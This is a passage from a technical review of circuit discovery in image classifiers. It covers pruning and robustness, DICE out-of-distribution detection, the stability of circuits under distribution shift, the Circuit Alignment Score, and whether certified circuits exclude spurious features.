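Pruning never raised accuracy on ImageNet-A, so removing weights doesn't by itself recover correct answers that the full model was suppressing. A pruned classifier still has to recognise the wrong classes as well as the right one, so this result fits the suspicion that class circuits gain accuracy largely by weakening the evidence for wrong classes. It doesn't prove this, because Hooker and colleagues chose which weights to remove by size, and a better rule might have removed more of the misleading evidence.

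They also measured something close to faithfulness by comparing, for each ordinary test image, the most common label among 30 pruned networks with the most common label among 30 unpruned ones. At 90% pruning, these labels differed on 5,136 of the 50,000 images (10%), although accuracy had fallen by only four points. Certified circuits must disagree with their full model on at least 17% of ordinary photographs. This suggests that class circuits depart further from their full model than even heavily pruned classifiers do, but the comparison is rough because the most common label hides disagreements between individual networks.

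The images on which the labels differed were already hard for the unpruned networks, which classified only 40% of them correctly. In a study with 85 volunteers, 59% of a sample of such images (pooled across pruning levels) showed several objects, compared with 40% of other images. Hooker and colleagues suggest that networks use much of their apparently spare capacity on unusual images like these. If so, a small subnetwork should usually do worse under distribution shift.

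### Pruning methods that improve robustness

That conclusion depends on the pruning method. In *A Winning Hand*, Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021) applied six methods from three families to five network designs, removing 50% to 95% of the weights. They trained the networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10-C, which corrupts the images in 15 ways, much as ImageNet-C does.

| Family | What happens to the weights | Accuracy on damaged pictures |
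|---|---|---|
| Traditional | The network trains normally, with pruning either during training or once at the end, followed by more training | Lower than the unpruned network's, especially at high sparsity |
| Rewinding | After each round of pruning, the remaining weights or the learning-rate schedule return to an early state, and training resumes | Moderately higher |
| Initialisation | The weights never train; a search removes connections from a random network until the rest classifies well | Substantially higher, sometimes with slightly lower ordinary accuracy |

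Hooker and colleagues used a traditional method, so the two studies agree where they overlap. The choice of dataset may also matter, because CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, which leaves a large network more spare capacity. When Hooker and colleagues removed 90% of the weights in their CIFAR-10 experiments, ordinary accuracy fell by just 0.4 points. Diffenderfer and colleagues likewise found that heavily pruned random networks were more robust when the starting network was larger.

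Diffenderfer and colleagues also found gains beyond the 15 kinds of damage in CIFAR-10-C when they added regular wave patterns to the pictures, from broad bands to fine stripes. With 80% of the weights removed, networks from the initialisation family had error rates up to 50 percentage points lower than the unpruned network's on some patterns, while traditional pruning raised the error rate by as much as 10 points. The CIFAR-10-C damage and the wave patterns are both synthetic, so these results are little evidence of how the networks would handle new backgrounds or poses.

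The study's headline result, 92.75% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, comes from combining pruning with other methods. A group of pruned networks was trained on altered images, and a separate module picks those best suited to the test images.

These results show that sparse networks can be robust, but they don't show that a trained network already contains a robust circuit, because the rewinding methods retrain the weights and the initialisation methods start from an untrained network.

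### Better subnetworks inside biased networks

*Can Subnetwork Structure Be the Key to Out-of-Distribution Generalization?* (Zhang, Ahuja and colleagues, 2021) describes a more relevant experiment, which took a network that relied on a misleading cue, froze its weights, and looked for a part that didn't rely on the cue. The cue was the colour of handwritten digits. Each digit had its own colour in all the images of one training set and in 90% of the images in another. The test images had random colours, and an ordinary network's accuracy on them fell to 58%.

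They found that the network contained a subnetwork that recognised digits well whatever their colour. But they had searched for it using labelled digits with random colours, so the experiment doesn't show that selection on ordinary images would find it.

Zhang and colleagues then tried a practical version that chooses the weights using only the biased training images, resets them to their starting values and retrains them. Accuracy on randomly coloured digits rose from 58% to 73%, still far below the 99% of a network trained on random colours from the start. The choice of weights mattered, since random subnetworks stayed below 60% after retraining, even with the same share of weights in each layer as the subnetwork found with random colours. The certified circuits have not yet been compared with random subnetworks matched in this way.

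The gains were smaller with more realistic pictures. For objects cut out of photographs and pasted onto coloured backgrounds, accuracy rose from 44% to 55%. When the backgrounds were photographs of scenery, it rose only from 37% to 39%, a gain within the reported uncertainty.

No subnetwork can use a feature that the full model never learned. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) tested subnetworks on composite images in which a simple cue predicted the label perfectly during training. The full network had learned to ignore the half of the image with the harder feature, and its subnetworks did no better than chance when the cue stopped predicting the label. *Training Debiased Subnetworks with Contrastive Weight Pruning* (2022) argues more generally, on theoretical grounds, that standard pruning leaves an unavoidable generalisation gap when a misleading cue is strong. Selection favours keeping the cue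 as long as it predicts the label on the images used for selection.

The closest study to the work on class circuits is *Bias In, Bias Out?* (De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues, 2026), which removes whole filters and leaves the remaining weights unchanged, so any improvement must come from the removal. Its method, BISE, chooses which filters to remove by giving extra weight to the rare training images in which the cue and the label disagree. It also trains a small extra classifier to predict the cue from the network's internal features, and favours subnetworks in which the cue is hard to predict.

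The table gives accuracy on test images where the cue no longer predicts the label. The cue is the background colour for the digits and the type of image damage for CIFAR-10.

| Training images | Share in which the cue matches the label | Full model | Subnetwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 99% | 88.9% | 95.7% |
| Digits | 99.5% | 75.1% | 91.2% |
| Digits | 99.7% | 66.1% | 88.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95% | 47.2% | 55.4% |
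| CIFAR-10 | 98% | 33.4% | 42.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99% | 26.9% | 23.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 22.0% | 21.9% |

This is good evidence that removing components can remove misleading information, because a single subnetwork had to tell all ten digits apart and couldn't have improved by favouring one of them. The same effect could explain some of the gain in the ResNet-101 circuits, although the subnetworks improved by at most 22 points, compared with 87 for certified circuits on ImageNet-A.

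Removal alone failed at the two strongest biases on CIFAR-10. When De Moura Matos and colleagues also retrained the remaining weights at the 99% level, accuracy rose from 23% to 42%. Apparently, either the full model had learned too little about the objects for a frozen subnetwork to do well, or the search had failed to find the right filters. The 23% figure has an uncertainty of ±11 points, which suggests that the search was at least unreliable.

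BISE also requires a label for the cue in each training image, which a circuit researcher normally lacks. In a test on the digits at the 99% level, De Moura Matos and colleagues switched off both parts of the method that use these labels. The subnetwork still improved on the full model, with 91.9% accuracy, but the complete method reached 96.1%. (The 96.1% is slightly higher than the figure in the table because they used unbiased validation images to pick the best subnetwork in this test.) Removing the filters with the smallest weights did not improve on the full model at any sparsity.

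The method can also work when the cue labels are guessed. De Moura Matos and colleagues tested this on celebrity photographs, where the task was to predict hair colour and the misleading cue was gender. They briefly trained a second network and used its predictions in place of the cue labels. The resulting subnetwork of a ResNet-18 scored 85.1%, compared with 76.5% for the full model. They report this result for their three best runs, so it is probably somewhat inflated.

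### Rejecting unknown objects

A crocodile circuit should give "crocodile" a low score when it receives a picture of a boat. Measuring this takes an out-of-distribution detector, because accuracy doesn't capture it. In *DICE*, Sun and Li (2021) built such a detector by removing connections from a classifier's final layer.

1. For each channel $i$ and class $c$, multiply the channel's activation $h_i(x)$ by its weight $w_{ic}$ for the class, and average over all the ordinary training images: $V_{ic} = \mathbb{E}[w_{ic}\,h_i(x)]$.
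2. Keep the weights with the largest $V_{ic}$ and set the others to zero.
3. For a new image, compute the class scores $f_c(x)$ from the remaining weights and combine them into $S(x) = \log \sum_c \exp f_c(x)$, which is close to the highest class score when one class is well ahead.
4. Accept the image as a known object if $S(x)$ is above a threshold, set so that 95% of ordinary images pass.

The quantity in step 1 is the relevance score from the toy classifier, except that DICE averages it over images of every class. The final layer of a ResNet-50 connects 2,048 channels to 1,000 classes, so it has about two million weights. Sun and Li removed 70% of them.

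The toy classifier shows why this helps. A heron photograph has water at 3, brightness at 6, feathers at 5 and everything else at 0. Averaged over this photograph and the first crocodile photograph, the largest contributions are feathers to heron (10.5), scales to crocodile (7.5) and teeth to crocodile (4.5). Suppose DICE keeps these three connections and drops those from water to heron (4) and from water to crocodile (2). The classifier then receives a boat photograph with water at 10, brightness at 6 and everything else at 0.

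| Photograph | $S(x)$ with all connections | $S(x)$ with three connections |
|---|---|---|
| Crocodile | 25 | 24 |
| Heron | 21 | 15 |
| Boat | 20 | 0.7 |

With all its connections, the network scores the boat almost as highly as the heron. The water channel contributes only a little on ordinary photographs, but it can dominate on an unusual one. Removing the water channel's connections lowers the heron's score by a few points and eliminates nearly all of the boat's score.

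Sun and Li tested DICE on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Their unknown images came from four collections with no ImageNet categories: iNaturalist, the scene collections SUN and Places, and a set of textures. The table gives the false-positive rate, the share of unknown images that the detector accepts as known. ReAct, an earlier method, limits unusually high activations.

| | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
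|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 56% | 59% | 65% | 54% | 58% |
| DICE | 26% | 35% | 46% | 32% | 35% |
| ReAct | 20% | 24% | 34% | 47% | 31% |
| DICE and ReAct | 19% | 25% | 37% | 28% | 27% |

DICE cut the average false-positive rate from 58% to 35%, and adding it to ReAct cut the rate by a further four points. These 2021 results are a poor guide to the best current detectors, but they compare the same network with and without the extra weights, which is what matters for circuits. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) cites LINe, a 2023 detector by Ahn, Park and Kim that relies on important neurons.

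Sun and Li explain the improvement in terms of variance. If the channels' contributions to a class vary independently with standard deviations $\sigma_i$, removing a set of them reduces the variance of the class score by

$$\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{removed}} \sigma_i^2$$

Unknown images then produce fewer accidental high scores. But this formula holds for any set of channels, useful or not, so it can't be the whole explanation. The scores of known and unknown images must also stay far apart on average. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, Sun and Li found that the gap between the average top scores grew slightly, from 6.7 to 7.3, when they removed 70% of the weights.

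Other ways of removing 70% of the final layer did much worse on ImageNet. Removing the smallest weights gave a false-positive rate of 53%. Removing whole channels with the smallest overall weights gave 91%, about as bad as guessing.

That last result suggests that circuits could have the same problem, because they also remove whole channels. The comparison is imperfect, since Sun and Li ranked the channels by weight size rather than relevance. DICE can disconnect a channel from one class and leave it connected to another, so each class can keep the channels that provide its best evidence, whereas a channel dropped from a class circuit is lost to every class.

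DICE also does not need its reduced layer to choose labels. The original layer can classify the images DICE accepts, so accuracy on those images is unchanged. DICE's success shows that the strongest connections help recognise unfamiliar input, but not whether they would give better labels under a covariate shift such as blur.

The same kind of test would work on a class circuit. A researcher could set a threshold on the circuit's alligator score that 95% of ordinary alligator photographs pass, then count how many unknown objects also pass. Doing the same with the full model's alligator score would give a fair baseline. Because the test uses only the alligator score, lowering the scores of other classes would give the circuit no advantage. The four collections that Sun and Li used would suit this test better than the deliberately confusing images in ImageNet-O.

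A relevance circuit for herons in the toy classifier would do poorly on this test. It keeps water and feathers, so it scores the boat at 20 for heron and the real heron at 21, as the full model does. It keeps water because its channels are selected only on photographs of herons, which usually stand in water.

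## Whether the same circuit is found again on shifted images

If a researcher selected the toy heron circuit again using photographs of herons in dry fields, the new circuit would probably not include the water channel. A researcher could therefore test a circuit's structure, rather than its accuracy, by selecting one circuit for a class on ordinary images and another on shifted images, then counting the components they share.

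On most of the shifted test sets, certified circuits from ResNets were found again more consistently than ordinary ones. Two other groups found that changes in a model's circuits help predict the model's accuracy under shift. But a circuit can keep the same components and still fail on the new images, so these results don't show whether a circuit found on ImageNet keeps its accuracy.

### Overlap and its chance level

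The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), also called Jaccard similarity. For circuits $C_1$ and $C_2$,

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|C_1 \cap C_2|}{|C_1 \cup C_2|}$$

Intersection over union (IoU) is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with no channels in common. In the toy classifier, the activation circuit (brightness, scales, water) and the rank circuit (brightness, scales, teeth) share two of the four channels that appear in either, so their IoU is 0.5.

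Large circuits overlap a good deal by chance. Suppose two circuits each keep a random fraction $K$ of $N$ components. Any given component is in both with probability $K^2$, so the circuits share about $K^2N$ components, and about $(2K - K^2)N$ are in at least one of them. The expected overlap is therefore roughly

$$\frac{K^2}{2K-K^2} = \frac{K}{2-K}$$

| Circuit size $K$ | IoU expected by chance | Lowest possible IoU |
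|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.34 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

An IoU of 0.5 is twice chance for circuits that keep 40% of the components, but slightly below chance for circuits that keep 70%.

The formula assumes that the circuits keep the same fraction of every layer. If they don't, chance overlap can be much higher. Suppose a network has two layers of equal size, and both circuits keep a random 80% of the first layer and none of the second. Each circuit still has $K = 0.4$ overall, but the expected IoU is 0.8/1.2, or 0.67. This matters for certified circuits, which can keep different fractions of different layers.

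Circuits for different classes provide a stricter baseline for overlap than random circuits. Almost every class needs channels for edges and simple textures, so a crocodile circuit and a piano circuit will share some components. The overlap between crocodile circuits found on original and shifted images is informative only to the extent that it exceeds the overlap between circuits for different classes.

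### Selecting ResNet circuits again on shifted photographs

For each class, Anani and colleagues selected one circuit on ImageNet and another on each shifted test set, then measured how much the ImageNet circuit overlapped with each of the others, using IoU. Certified circuits generally had a higher median overlap than ordinary ones, and their overlaps varied less between classes. The advantage was largest on OOD-CV and ImageNet-A, where certification had also raised accuracy most.

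Circuit size probably doesn't explain the certified circuits' advantage, because they are usually smaller than ordinary circuits and so should overlap less by chance. But their uneven spread across layers could increase chance overlap, and the comparison has no baseline from other classes to show how much of the overlap is specific to the class.

Anani and colleagues also measured overlap at only one circuit size per test set, the size at which certified circuits had their largest lead in accuracy. They report leads of 100% on OOD-CV and 85% on ImageNet-A, presumably relative gains at those sizes, compared with 28% and 56% when each kind of circuit is tested at its best size. A plot of overlap against circuit size would show whether the advantage in overlap holds at other sizes.

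ImageNet-O was the exception, with overlap varying widely between classes for both kinds of circuit. Anani and colleagues attribute this to circuits reconfiguring differently for different classes, but the probable labels would explain it more simply. The walruses and sea lions in the "dugong" folder look somewhat like dugongs, but there is no reason to expect a circuit selected on the warbler and the flytrap in the "rock beauty" folder to match one selected on rock beauties.

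Small samples could add to the variation. ImageNet-O averages ten images per class, so each run of the certification procedure would use about four of them after the random deletions. Circuits selected on so few images would differ from the ImageNet circuits even without a distribution shift.

ImageNet-A has more images, about 37 per class, but the full ResNet-101 misclassifies 93% of them. The selection procedure still works on these images, because a channel's relevance to the alligator score is well defined even when the network predicts "cliff". However, the resulting circuit describes the evidence for "alligator" mostly in photographs the network misclassified, whereas the ImageNet circuit describes it mostly in photographs the network classified correctly. Using only correctly classified images would avoid this mismatch but leave just two or three photographs per class.

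### Repeated runs on the same photographs

Certification deletes photographs at random, so two runs on the same discovery set can produce slightly different circuits. To measure this, Anani and colleagues ran the procedure 40 times for each of 100 ImageNet classes and compared every pair of runs. The average IoU was 0.973, and it stayed above 0.95 even for the ten least stable classes.

Two circuits of equal size with an IoU of $J$ share a fraction $2J/(1+J)$ of their components, so at 0.973 they share 98.6%. The differences probably come from channels near the cut-off of 982 selections in 1,000 runs, which can pass one time and narrowly miss the next.

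Anani and colleagues present this as an answer to Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, who found in 2025 that circuits in language models could vary substantially between runs. But the ordinary ResNet procedure averages fixed scores and keeps the highest, with no random step, so repeating it on the same photographs should give an IoU of 1. The IoU of 0.973 shows that 1,000 random deletions are enough to make certification repeatable. It doesn't show that certified circuits are more repeatable than ordinary ones, or that certification would find the same circuit from 50 new photographs of the same class.

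The shifted results are hard to interpret without that comparison. If circuits from two sets of ordinary crocodile photographs had an IoU of 0.7, then an IoU of 0.65 between circuits from ordinary and shifted photographs would mean that the shift had changed the circuit very little. If the two ordinary sets gave 0.95, an IoU of 0.65 would indicate a large change.

### Different circuits for the same class without any shift

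Żukowska and colleagues report this kind of baseline for their edge-level circuits, which consist of connections between the attention heads and MLP blocks of a vision transformer. They selected each class circuit using 128 images that the full model classified correctly. Circuits for the same class had IoUs of 0.6 to 0.8 when they were selected on different samples from the same distribution.

By the formula above, two such circuits of equal size share 75% to 89% of their connections. This is far above chance if the circuits are as small as those Żukowska and colleagues found in ViT-B, which needed fewer than 10% of the connections. It is also clearly higher than the overlap between circuits for different classes. Circuits for related classes overlapped more than circuits for unrelated ones. For example, the circuit for Pembroke corgis overlapped more with the circuit for Cardigan corgis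 than with the circuit for revolvers.

With this method, up to a quarter of a circuit's connections can change when the researcher draws another sample of the same kind of image. An IoU of 0.7 between a circuit from ordinary images and one from shifted images would therefore not be evidence that the shift had any effect on the circuit. This figure may not apply to the ResNet circuits, which consist of channels and are selected by a different procedure.

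Żukowska and colleagues attribute the differences to redundancy, meaning that the network has several partly separate ways of doing the same job. In the toy classifier, for example, suppose a researcher removes channels one at a time, keeping each removal only if the classifier still labels all three discovery photographs correctly. The procedure can end with only the scales channel or only the teeth channel, depending on which is removed first. Both circuits label all three photographs correctly, but their IoU is zero.

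Their own method also prunes step by step, so a small difference between samples could change an early decision and, as a result, later ones. They suggest thinking of circuit discovery as producing a distribution over plausible circuits rather than one true circuit.

Two circuits that both recognize crocodiles in ordinary images may not both work under distribution shift. On the close-up of open jaws, where no scales are visible, the teeth circuit correctly scores crocodile at 12 and heron at 0, while the scales circuit scores both at 0. On a crocodile with its mouth shut, the scales circuit would work and the teeth circuit would fail. A researcher who found one of these circuits and assumed it was the only one would reach the wrong conclusion about how well the model's crocodile recognition transfers.

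Two circuits may differ because the network has redundant ways to do the same computation, or because some connections matter so little that their inclusion is close to arbitrary. A researcher could distinguish these cases by running only the connections that the two circuits share. If the shared connections are as accurate as either full circuit, the other connections were unnecessary. If they fail while both full circuits work, each circuit must be completing the computation in its own way.

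### The Circuit Alignment Score

Banerjee and colleagues try to predict which full models will generalise best. They compare each class's circuit in one domain (a style of image, such as photographs or sketches) with every class's circuit in another.

For $c$ classes, let $S_{ij}$ be the similarity between the circuit for class $i$ in the first domain and the circuit for class $j$ in the second. The Circuit Alignment Score (CAS) is

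$$\mathrm{CAS} = \bar{S}_{\text{same}} - \bar{S}_{\text{different}}$$

Here $\bar{S}_{\text{same}}$ is the average of the $c$ similarities between circuits for the same class ($i = j$), and $\bar{S}_{\text{different}}$ is the average of the $c(c-1)$ similarities between circuits for different classes ($i \neq j$). The similarity measure is a graph kernel, which treats each circuit as a network of linked components and gives a value from 0 to 1. The default kernel counts the small branching patterns that two circuits share.

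The score can fall either because a class's circuit changes from one domain to the other (circuit drift) or because circuits for different classes become more alike (circuit entanglement). The table gives made-up similarities for crocodiles and herons.

| | Same class | Different classes | CAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable circuits | 0.9 and 0.8 | 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.60 |
| Drift | 0.5 and 0.4 | 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.20 |
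| Entanglement | 0.9 and 0.8 | 0.7 and 0.6 | 0.20 |

Measuring only same-class overlap would miss the entanglement. Subtracting the similarity between different classes also corrects for structure that all circuits share. The ResNet comparison did not include this correction.

The main test used PACS, a collection of images in seven classes and four domains (photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches). Banerjee and colleagues trained 48 models, combining four network designs, four training objectives and three kinds of regularisation. They trained each model on three of the domains, computed its average CAS over pairs of those three, and measured its accuracy on the fourth. They repeated this with each domain held out in turn. They also ran harder versions of the test on Office-Home (65 classes in four domains) and DomainNet (345 classes in six).

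The next table gives the rank correlation between each predictor and accuracy on the held-out domain. A value of 1 means the predictor ranks the models in exactly the same order as accuracy does, and 0 means the two rankings are unrelated. CKA is a common measure of how similar two sets of activations are.

| Predictor | PACS | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAS, default kernel | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
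| CAS, random-walk kernel | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Accuracy on new images from the training domains | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| CKA | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

The comparison with CKA is hard to interpret because Banerjee and colleagues describe computing CKA from embeddings of the circuits in one part of the paper and from activations of the network's second-to-last layer in another, so it isn't clear what the 0.58 measures. Ordinary accuracy is a better benchmark, because anyone choosing a model already has it. CAS beats accuracy by 0.14 to 0.17 with the default kernel but by only about 0.02 with the random-walk kernel, so its advantage depends heavily on how the researcher measures similarity between graphs.

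Circuits also changed more under larger shifts. Averaged over the 48 models, CAS was 0.62 between paintings and photographs but 0.28 between photographs and sketches. In another experiment, Banerjee and colleagues used an image generator to change images gradually from painting-like to photographic. CAS fell steadily in all four network designs, with every kernel tested.

These circuits cover only a small part of each model. Banerjee and colleagues froze networks trained on ImageNet and added small trainable modules, called adapters, at a few late points. The circuits consist of units in the adapters, plus attention heads in the vision transformer. The ResNet-50 circuits contain none of the original ImageNet channels, so the results don't show whether circuits made of those channels are stable.

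### What the score needs and assumes

Banerjee and colleagues describe CAS as a prediction from "a trained model's weights alone, without any target-domain data". In their experiments, they do compute the score without the target domain, comparing circuits only across the domains on which the model trained. A user could therefore rank models by CAS before seeing any sketches.

The claim about weights alone is misleading, however, because extracting a circuit means running labelled images through the network and measuring the effect of setting a unit to zero. CAS also needs at least two labelled domains to compare. When Banerjee and colleagues used only one, the score's rank correlation with accuracy fell to between 0.39 and 0.52. Someone with a standard ImageNet classifier and only ordinary ImageNet photographs would need a second labelled collection to use CAS as intended.

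The theory behind the score has two parts. A theorem covers how well a few domains can estimate the average CAS over all domains. Suppose two models differ by $m$ in their true average scores, and the difference varies between domains with variance $\sigma^2$. After sampling $M$ domains independently, the chance of putting the two models in the wrong order is at most

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{M\,m^2}$$

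With three domains and $\sigma = m$, the limit is one in three, so the theorem guarantees little for collections as small as PACS. It also requires the sampled domains to be representative of those the model will later be used on, which may not be true of three picture styles that happen to be in a dataset.

Banerjee and colleagues assume, but don't prove, that whenever one model is more accurate than another across domains, its true average CAS is also higher. They offer their experiments as support and acknowledge that the relation holds only approximately, with most errors among models of similar accuracy. Their claim that CAS is a "provably consistent predictor" depends on this assumption.

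They prove that a model with perfect accuracy in every domain must have stable and distinct circuits. But the proof assumes that for each class and each pair of domains, some image could belong to either domain. This is hard to accept for photographs and sketches, and they measured almost no overlap between the features of the two. The correlations are therefore much better evidence for CAS than the proof is.

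### Circuit changes within one model

CAS compares many models, but *Inside-Out* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also tracks how a single vision transformer's circuit changes as its input changes. Its Circuit Shift Score is the distance between the model's circuits on ordinary and new data. One version is the Jaccard distance, $1 - \mathrm{IoU}$, between the sets of strongest connections. Others compare the strengths of all connections or the overall shape of the graphs.

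The purpose is to detect, without labels for the new images, when a deployed model has started to fail. One test runs an ImageNet-trained transformer on 27 shifted collections. Twenty-five of them cover five kinds of damage, including defocus blur, at five severities each. The other two are ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-v2, a newer set of ordinary photographs. The test resembles the ResNet experiment on rediscovered circuits, but here the circuit describes the model's behaviour on a whole collection rather than on one class.

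When Banerjee and colleagues compared the two scores on vision transformers, the Circuit Shift Score had a rank correlation with accuracy of 0.98 on PACS, compared with 0.91 for CAS. On DomainNet, its correlation was slightly lower than that of CAS, at 0.70 compared with 0.74. The Circuit Shift Score has the advantage of using unlabelled images from the new domain, and it needs a calibration set of artificially altered images to turn distances into predicted accuracies.

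High correlations on PACS should be read with some caution. To test the shift score, Peng and colleagues made nine shifted sets by randomly splitting each of three domains into three parts. Parts of the same domain should have similar circuits and similar accuracy, so the nine points provide little more evidence than three independent cases would.

Peng and colleagues also tested circuit measures that rank models before deployment. Across the 12 ways of training on one PACS domain and testing on another, one measure had an average rank correlation of about 0.90 with accuracy on the new domain. Accuracy on the training domain had a correlation of about 0.88, so the circuit measure added very little for choosing the best model. It did fit the actual accuracies better, explaining 86% of their variance on average, compared with 77%.

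Their models ranged from transformers trained from scratch, which averaged 48% on ordinary PACS images, to pretrained ones that averaged up to 97%. Almost any measure of quality would help rank models this varied. In the test by Banerjee and colleagues, ordinary accuracy reached only 0.73, so circuits had more room to improve on it.

### Stable structure and accuracy

Suppose a second set of crocodile photographs shows the animals almost submerged. The scales and teeth channels are each at 1, the water channel is at 10, and every other channel is at 0. The relevance scores are 3 for scales, 3 for teeth and 10 for water, so the procedure selects the same three channels as before, and the IoU is 1. But the circuit scores crocodile at 16 and heron at 20, so it misclassifies every photograph in the set. The full model gives the same scores and misclassifies them too.

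Two circuits can also both be accurate without overlapping. The scales circuit and the teeth circuit share no channels, but both work on any crocodile with visible scales and teeth. Accuracy therefore can't be inferred from either high or low overlap. Overlap shows whether the same components matter most, but not whether they respond strongly enough to produce the right answer.

CAS and the Circuit Shift Score both predict the accuracy of the full model, which also limits them as evidence about fixed circuits. A model with stable circuits may be more robust, perhaps because a good training objective produces both stability and accuracy. This wouldn't establish that a circuit selected on photographs still works on sketches when every other component is set to zero.

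On ImageNet-A, certified circuits in ResNet-101 overlap with their ImageNet versions more than ordinary circuits do, and they score 94% on their own, but the full model scores 7%. So stable circuits for a class don't guarantee an accurate model. One possible reason is that the channels supporting "alligator" stay much the same while those supporting "cliff" become more active. Comparing only the alligator circuits would not reveal this.

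Anani and colleagues could test more directly whether stability helps a circuit transfer. They already have the data to compare, for each class, the overlap between the ImageNet and ImageNet-A circuits with the share of accuracy that the ImageNet circuit keeps on ImageNet-A. The main evidence for the link so far is that OOD-CV and ImageNet-A show the largest gains in both overlap and accuracy. A correlation across classes would be much stronger evidence.

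The rediscovered circuits could also be run on separate shifted photographs. If a circuit selected on ImageNet-A were much more accurate on these photographs than one of the same size selected on ImageNet, the ImageNet circuit must lack something useful. If the two were equally accurate despite a low IoU, their structural differences would matter little for accuracy.

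## Spurious features among the selected components

A circuit may fail on unusual photographs because some of its channels respond to things that usually appear with the object but aren't part of it, such as the wrist under a watch. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, call these spurious features and distinguish them from core features, which are always part of the object.

Anani and colleagues believe that certified circuits transfer better because certification leaves out spurious channels. But certification works by randomly deleting photographs, which mainly rules out channels that respond to something rare, whether or not it belongs to the object. When people labelled the most important features of an ImageNet classifier, about one in eight was spurious, and most of those would probably remain after certification.

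### The watch and the crocodile

For the class "digital watch", Anani and colleagues sorted the channels of ResNet-101 into three groups and displayed the most active ones in each layer. The channels certified as part of the circuit respond to watch faces and dials. The abstained channels, which the ordinary circuit included, respond mostly to hands, wrists and other patterns that aren't specific to watches. The channels certified as outside the circuit hardly respond to watch photographs. The certified circuit was 34% smaller than the ordinary one and 26% more accurate, presumably a relative gain like the others in the paper. For "African crocodile", certification kept channels for teeth and dropped one for birds, and the circuit reached 94% accuracy.

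These examples are suggestive, but Anani and colleagues don't say how they chose which classes to show. They also don't count how many abstained channels respond to something other than the object, either for these classes or across all 100. The channels shown are the most active in each group, but activity is a poor guide to influence, so the hand and wrist channels may have had little to do with the gain in accuracy.

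Anani and colleagues conclude from the gain that the abstained channels were "actively harmful" and biased the ordinary circuit towards things that accompany watches. But a channel that raises the "watch" score when it detects a wrist would help the circuit on most photographs of watches. If removing a channel raises accuracy on watches, the channel must have supported some other class more than it supported "watch". A hand channel could well have supported "band aid", since Singla and Feizi found that fingers are a spurious feature for that class. Removing it would then raise accuracy on watches by weakening "band aid", without making the circuit better at recognising watches.

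The bird channel, like the toy classifier's feathers channel, may have been responding correctly to a real bird. Some relevance scores, including ActGrad, also don't distinguish channels that raise the class score from channels that lower it. With such a relevance score, a bird channel could enter a crocodile circuit because it strongly lowers the crocodile score.

### Why an unstable channel need not be spurious

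The default procedure starts with 50 photographs and keeps about 20 of them in each run. Suppose a channel enters the circuit if its average score over the photographs kept is above 4. (In the real procedure, the cut-off depends on the scores of the other channels.) The table shows two invented channels for "digital watch".

| | Wrist channel | Buckle channel |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the watch | No | Yes |
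| Photographs in which it responds | 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Score on those photographs | 10 | 50 |
| Average score over all 50 | 9 | 5 |
| Share of runs that select it | Over 99.99% | 64% |
| Decision | Certified as in | Abstain |

An ordinary circuit would include both the wrist channel and the buckle channel. Certification keeps the wrist channel, which is spurious, and drops the buckle channel, which is real. On average, 18 of the 20 remaining photographs show a wrist, so the wrist channel is extremely unlikely to fall below the cut-off. Only two show a buckle on average. In 8% of runs none do, and in another 26% only one does, which is almost never enough to keep the buckle channel above the cut-off.

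Even a very high score doesn't get a very rare feature certified. If a channel responds to only $k$ of the photographs, the chance that none of them remains in a run is $0.6^k$. With $k = 5$ this is 7.8%, so the channel can appear in at most 92% of runs and can't reach the 95% threshold. Certification requires 982 selections in 1,000 runs, so a channel realistically needs to respond to at least eight of the 50 photographs.

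Certification should therefore be good at filtering out a cue that appears in only a few photographs, such as a bird standing beside one crocodile. But it would be equally good at filtering out a real part of the crocodile that only a few photographs show. It does not protect against a spurious cue that appears in nearly all of them.

Many real spurious features fall between these extremes. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) found in *Spurious Features Everywhere* that 15% of ImageNet's training images of hummingbirds show a whole bird feeder and another 15% show part of one. A random set of 50 of these images would contain about seven or eight whole feeders, which puts a channel that responds only to whole feeders near the limit. A channel that also responded to partial feeders would have about 15 supporting photographs. At least one of those photographs would remain in nearly every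 run, so certification would keep the channel if its score were far enough above the cut-off.

With a larger discovery set, the share of photographs containing such a cue varies less between random subsets. With 50 photographs, the share of clear feeders in a random subset typically varies by about six percentage points around 15%. With 500 and the same deletion probability, it varies by about two. If certification helps mainly by removing rare spurious cues, its advantage should shrink as the discovery set grows, as long as the deletion probability stays at 0.6. Anani and colleagues tested a radius of one edit with up to 1,000 photographs per class, so they may already have the results to check this.

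### Labelled features in ImageNet classifiers

Singla and Feizi measured how common spurious features are by asking people to label them. They used an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Adversarial training makes a network resist tiny, deliberate changes to its input and makes its features easier to visualise. For each class, they scored the last-layer channels by relevance, as in the toy classifier, and kept the top five.

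Five crowd workers then examined each channel. They saw the five images that activated it most, heatmaps of where it responded, and versions of the images altered to activate it more. The channel counted as core if most workers said it responded to the main object, and as spurious if most chose a separate object or the background.

*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the first study from 232 classes to all 1,000. Workers reviewed the top five channels for each class and judged 630 of the 5,000 class-channel pairs (12.6%) to be spurious. They judged at least one of the five channels spurious for 357 classes, and all five for 15 classes.

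These results are the best evidence against treating instability as a sign of spuriousness. An ordinary circuit with K = 0.4 keeps about 819 of the 2,048 channels in the last layer. A channel in the top five is so far above the cut-off that randomly deleting photographs would rarely remove it from the circuit. The figures may differ in the standard ResNet-101 that Anani and colleagues used. The labels are also imperfect. When other workers checked whether each channel responded to the same thing across many more images, they confirmed 96% of the core features but only 87% of the spurious ones.

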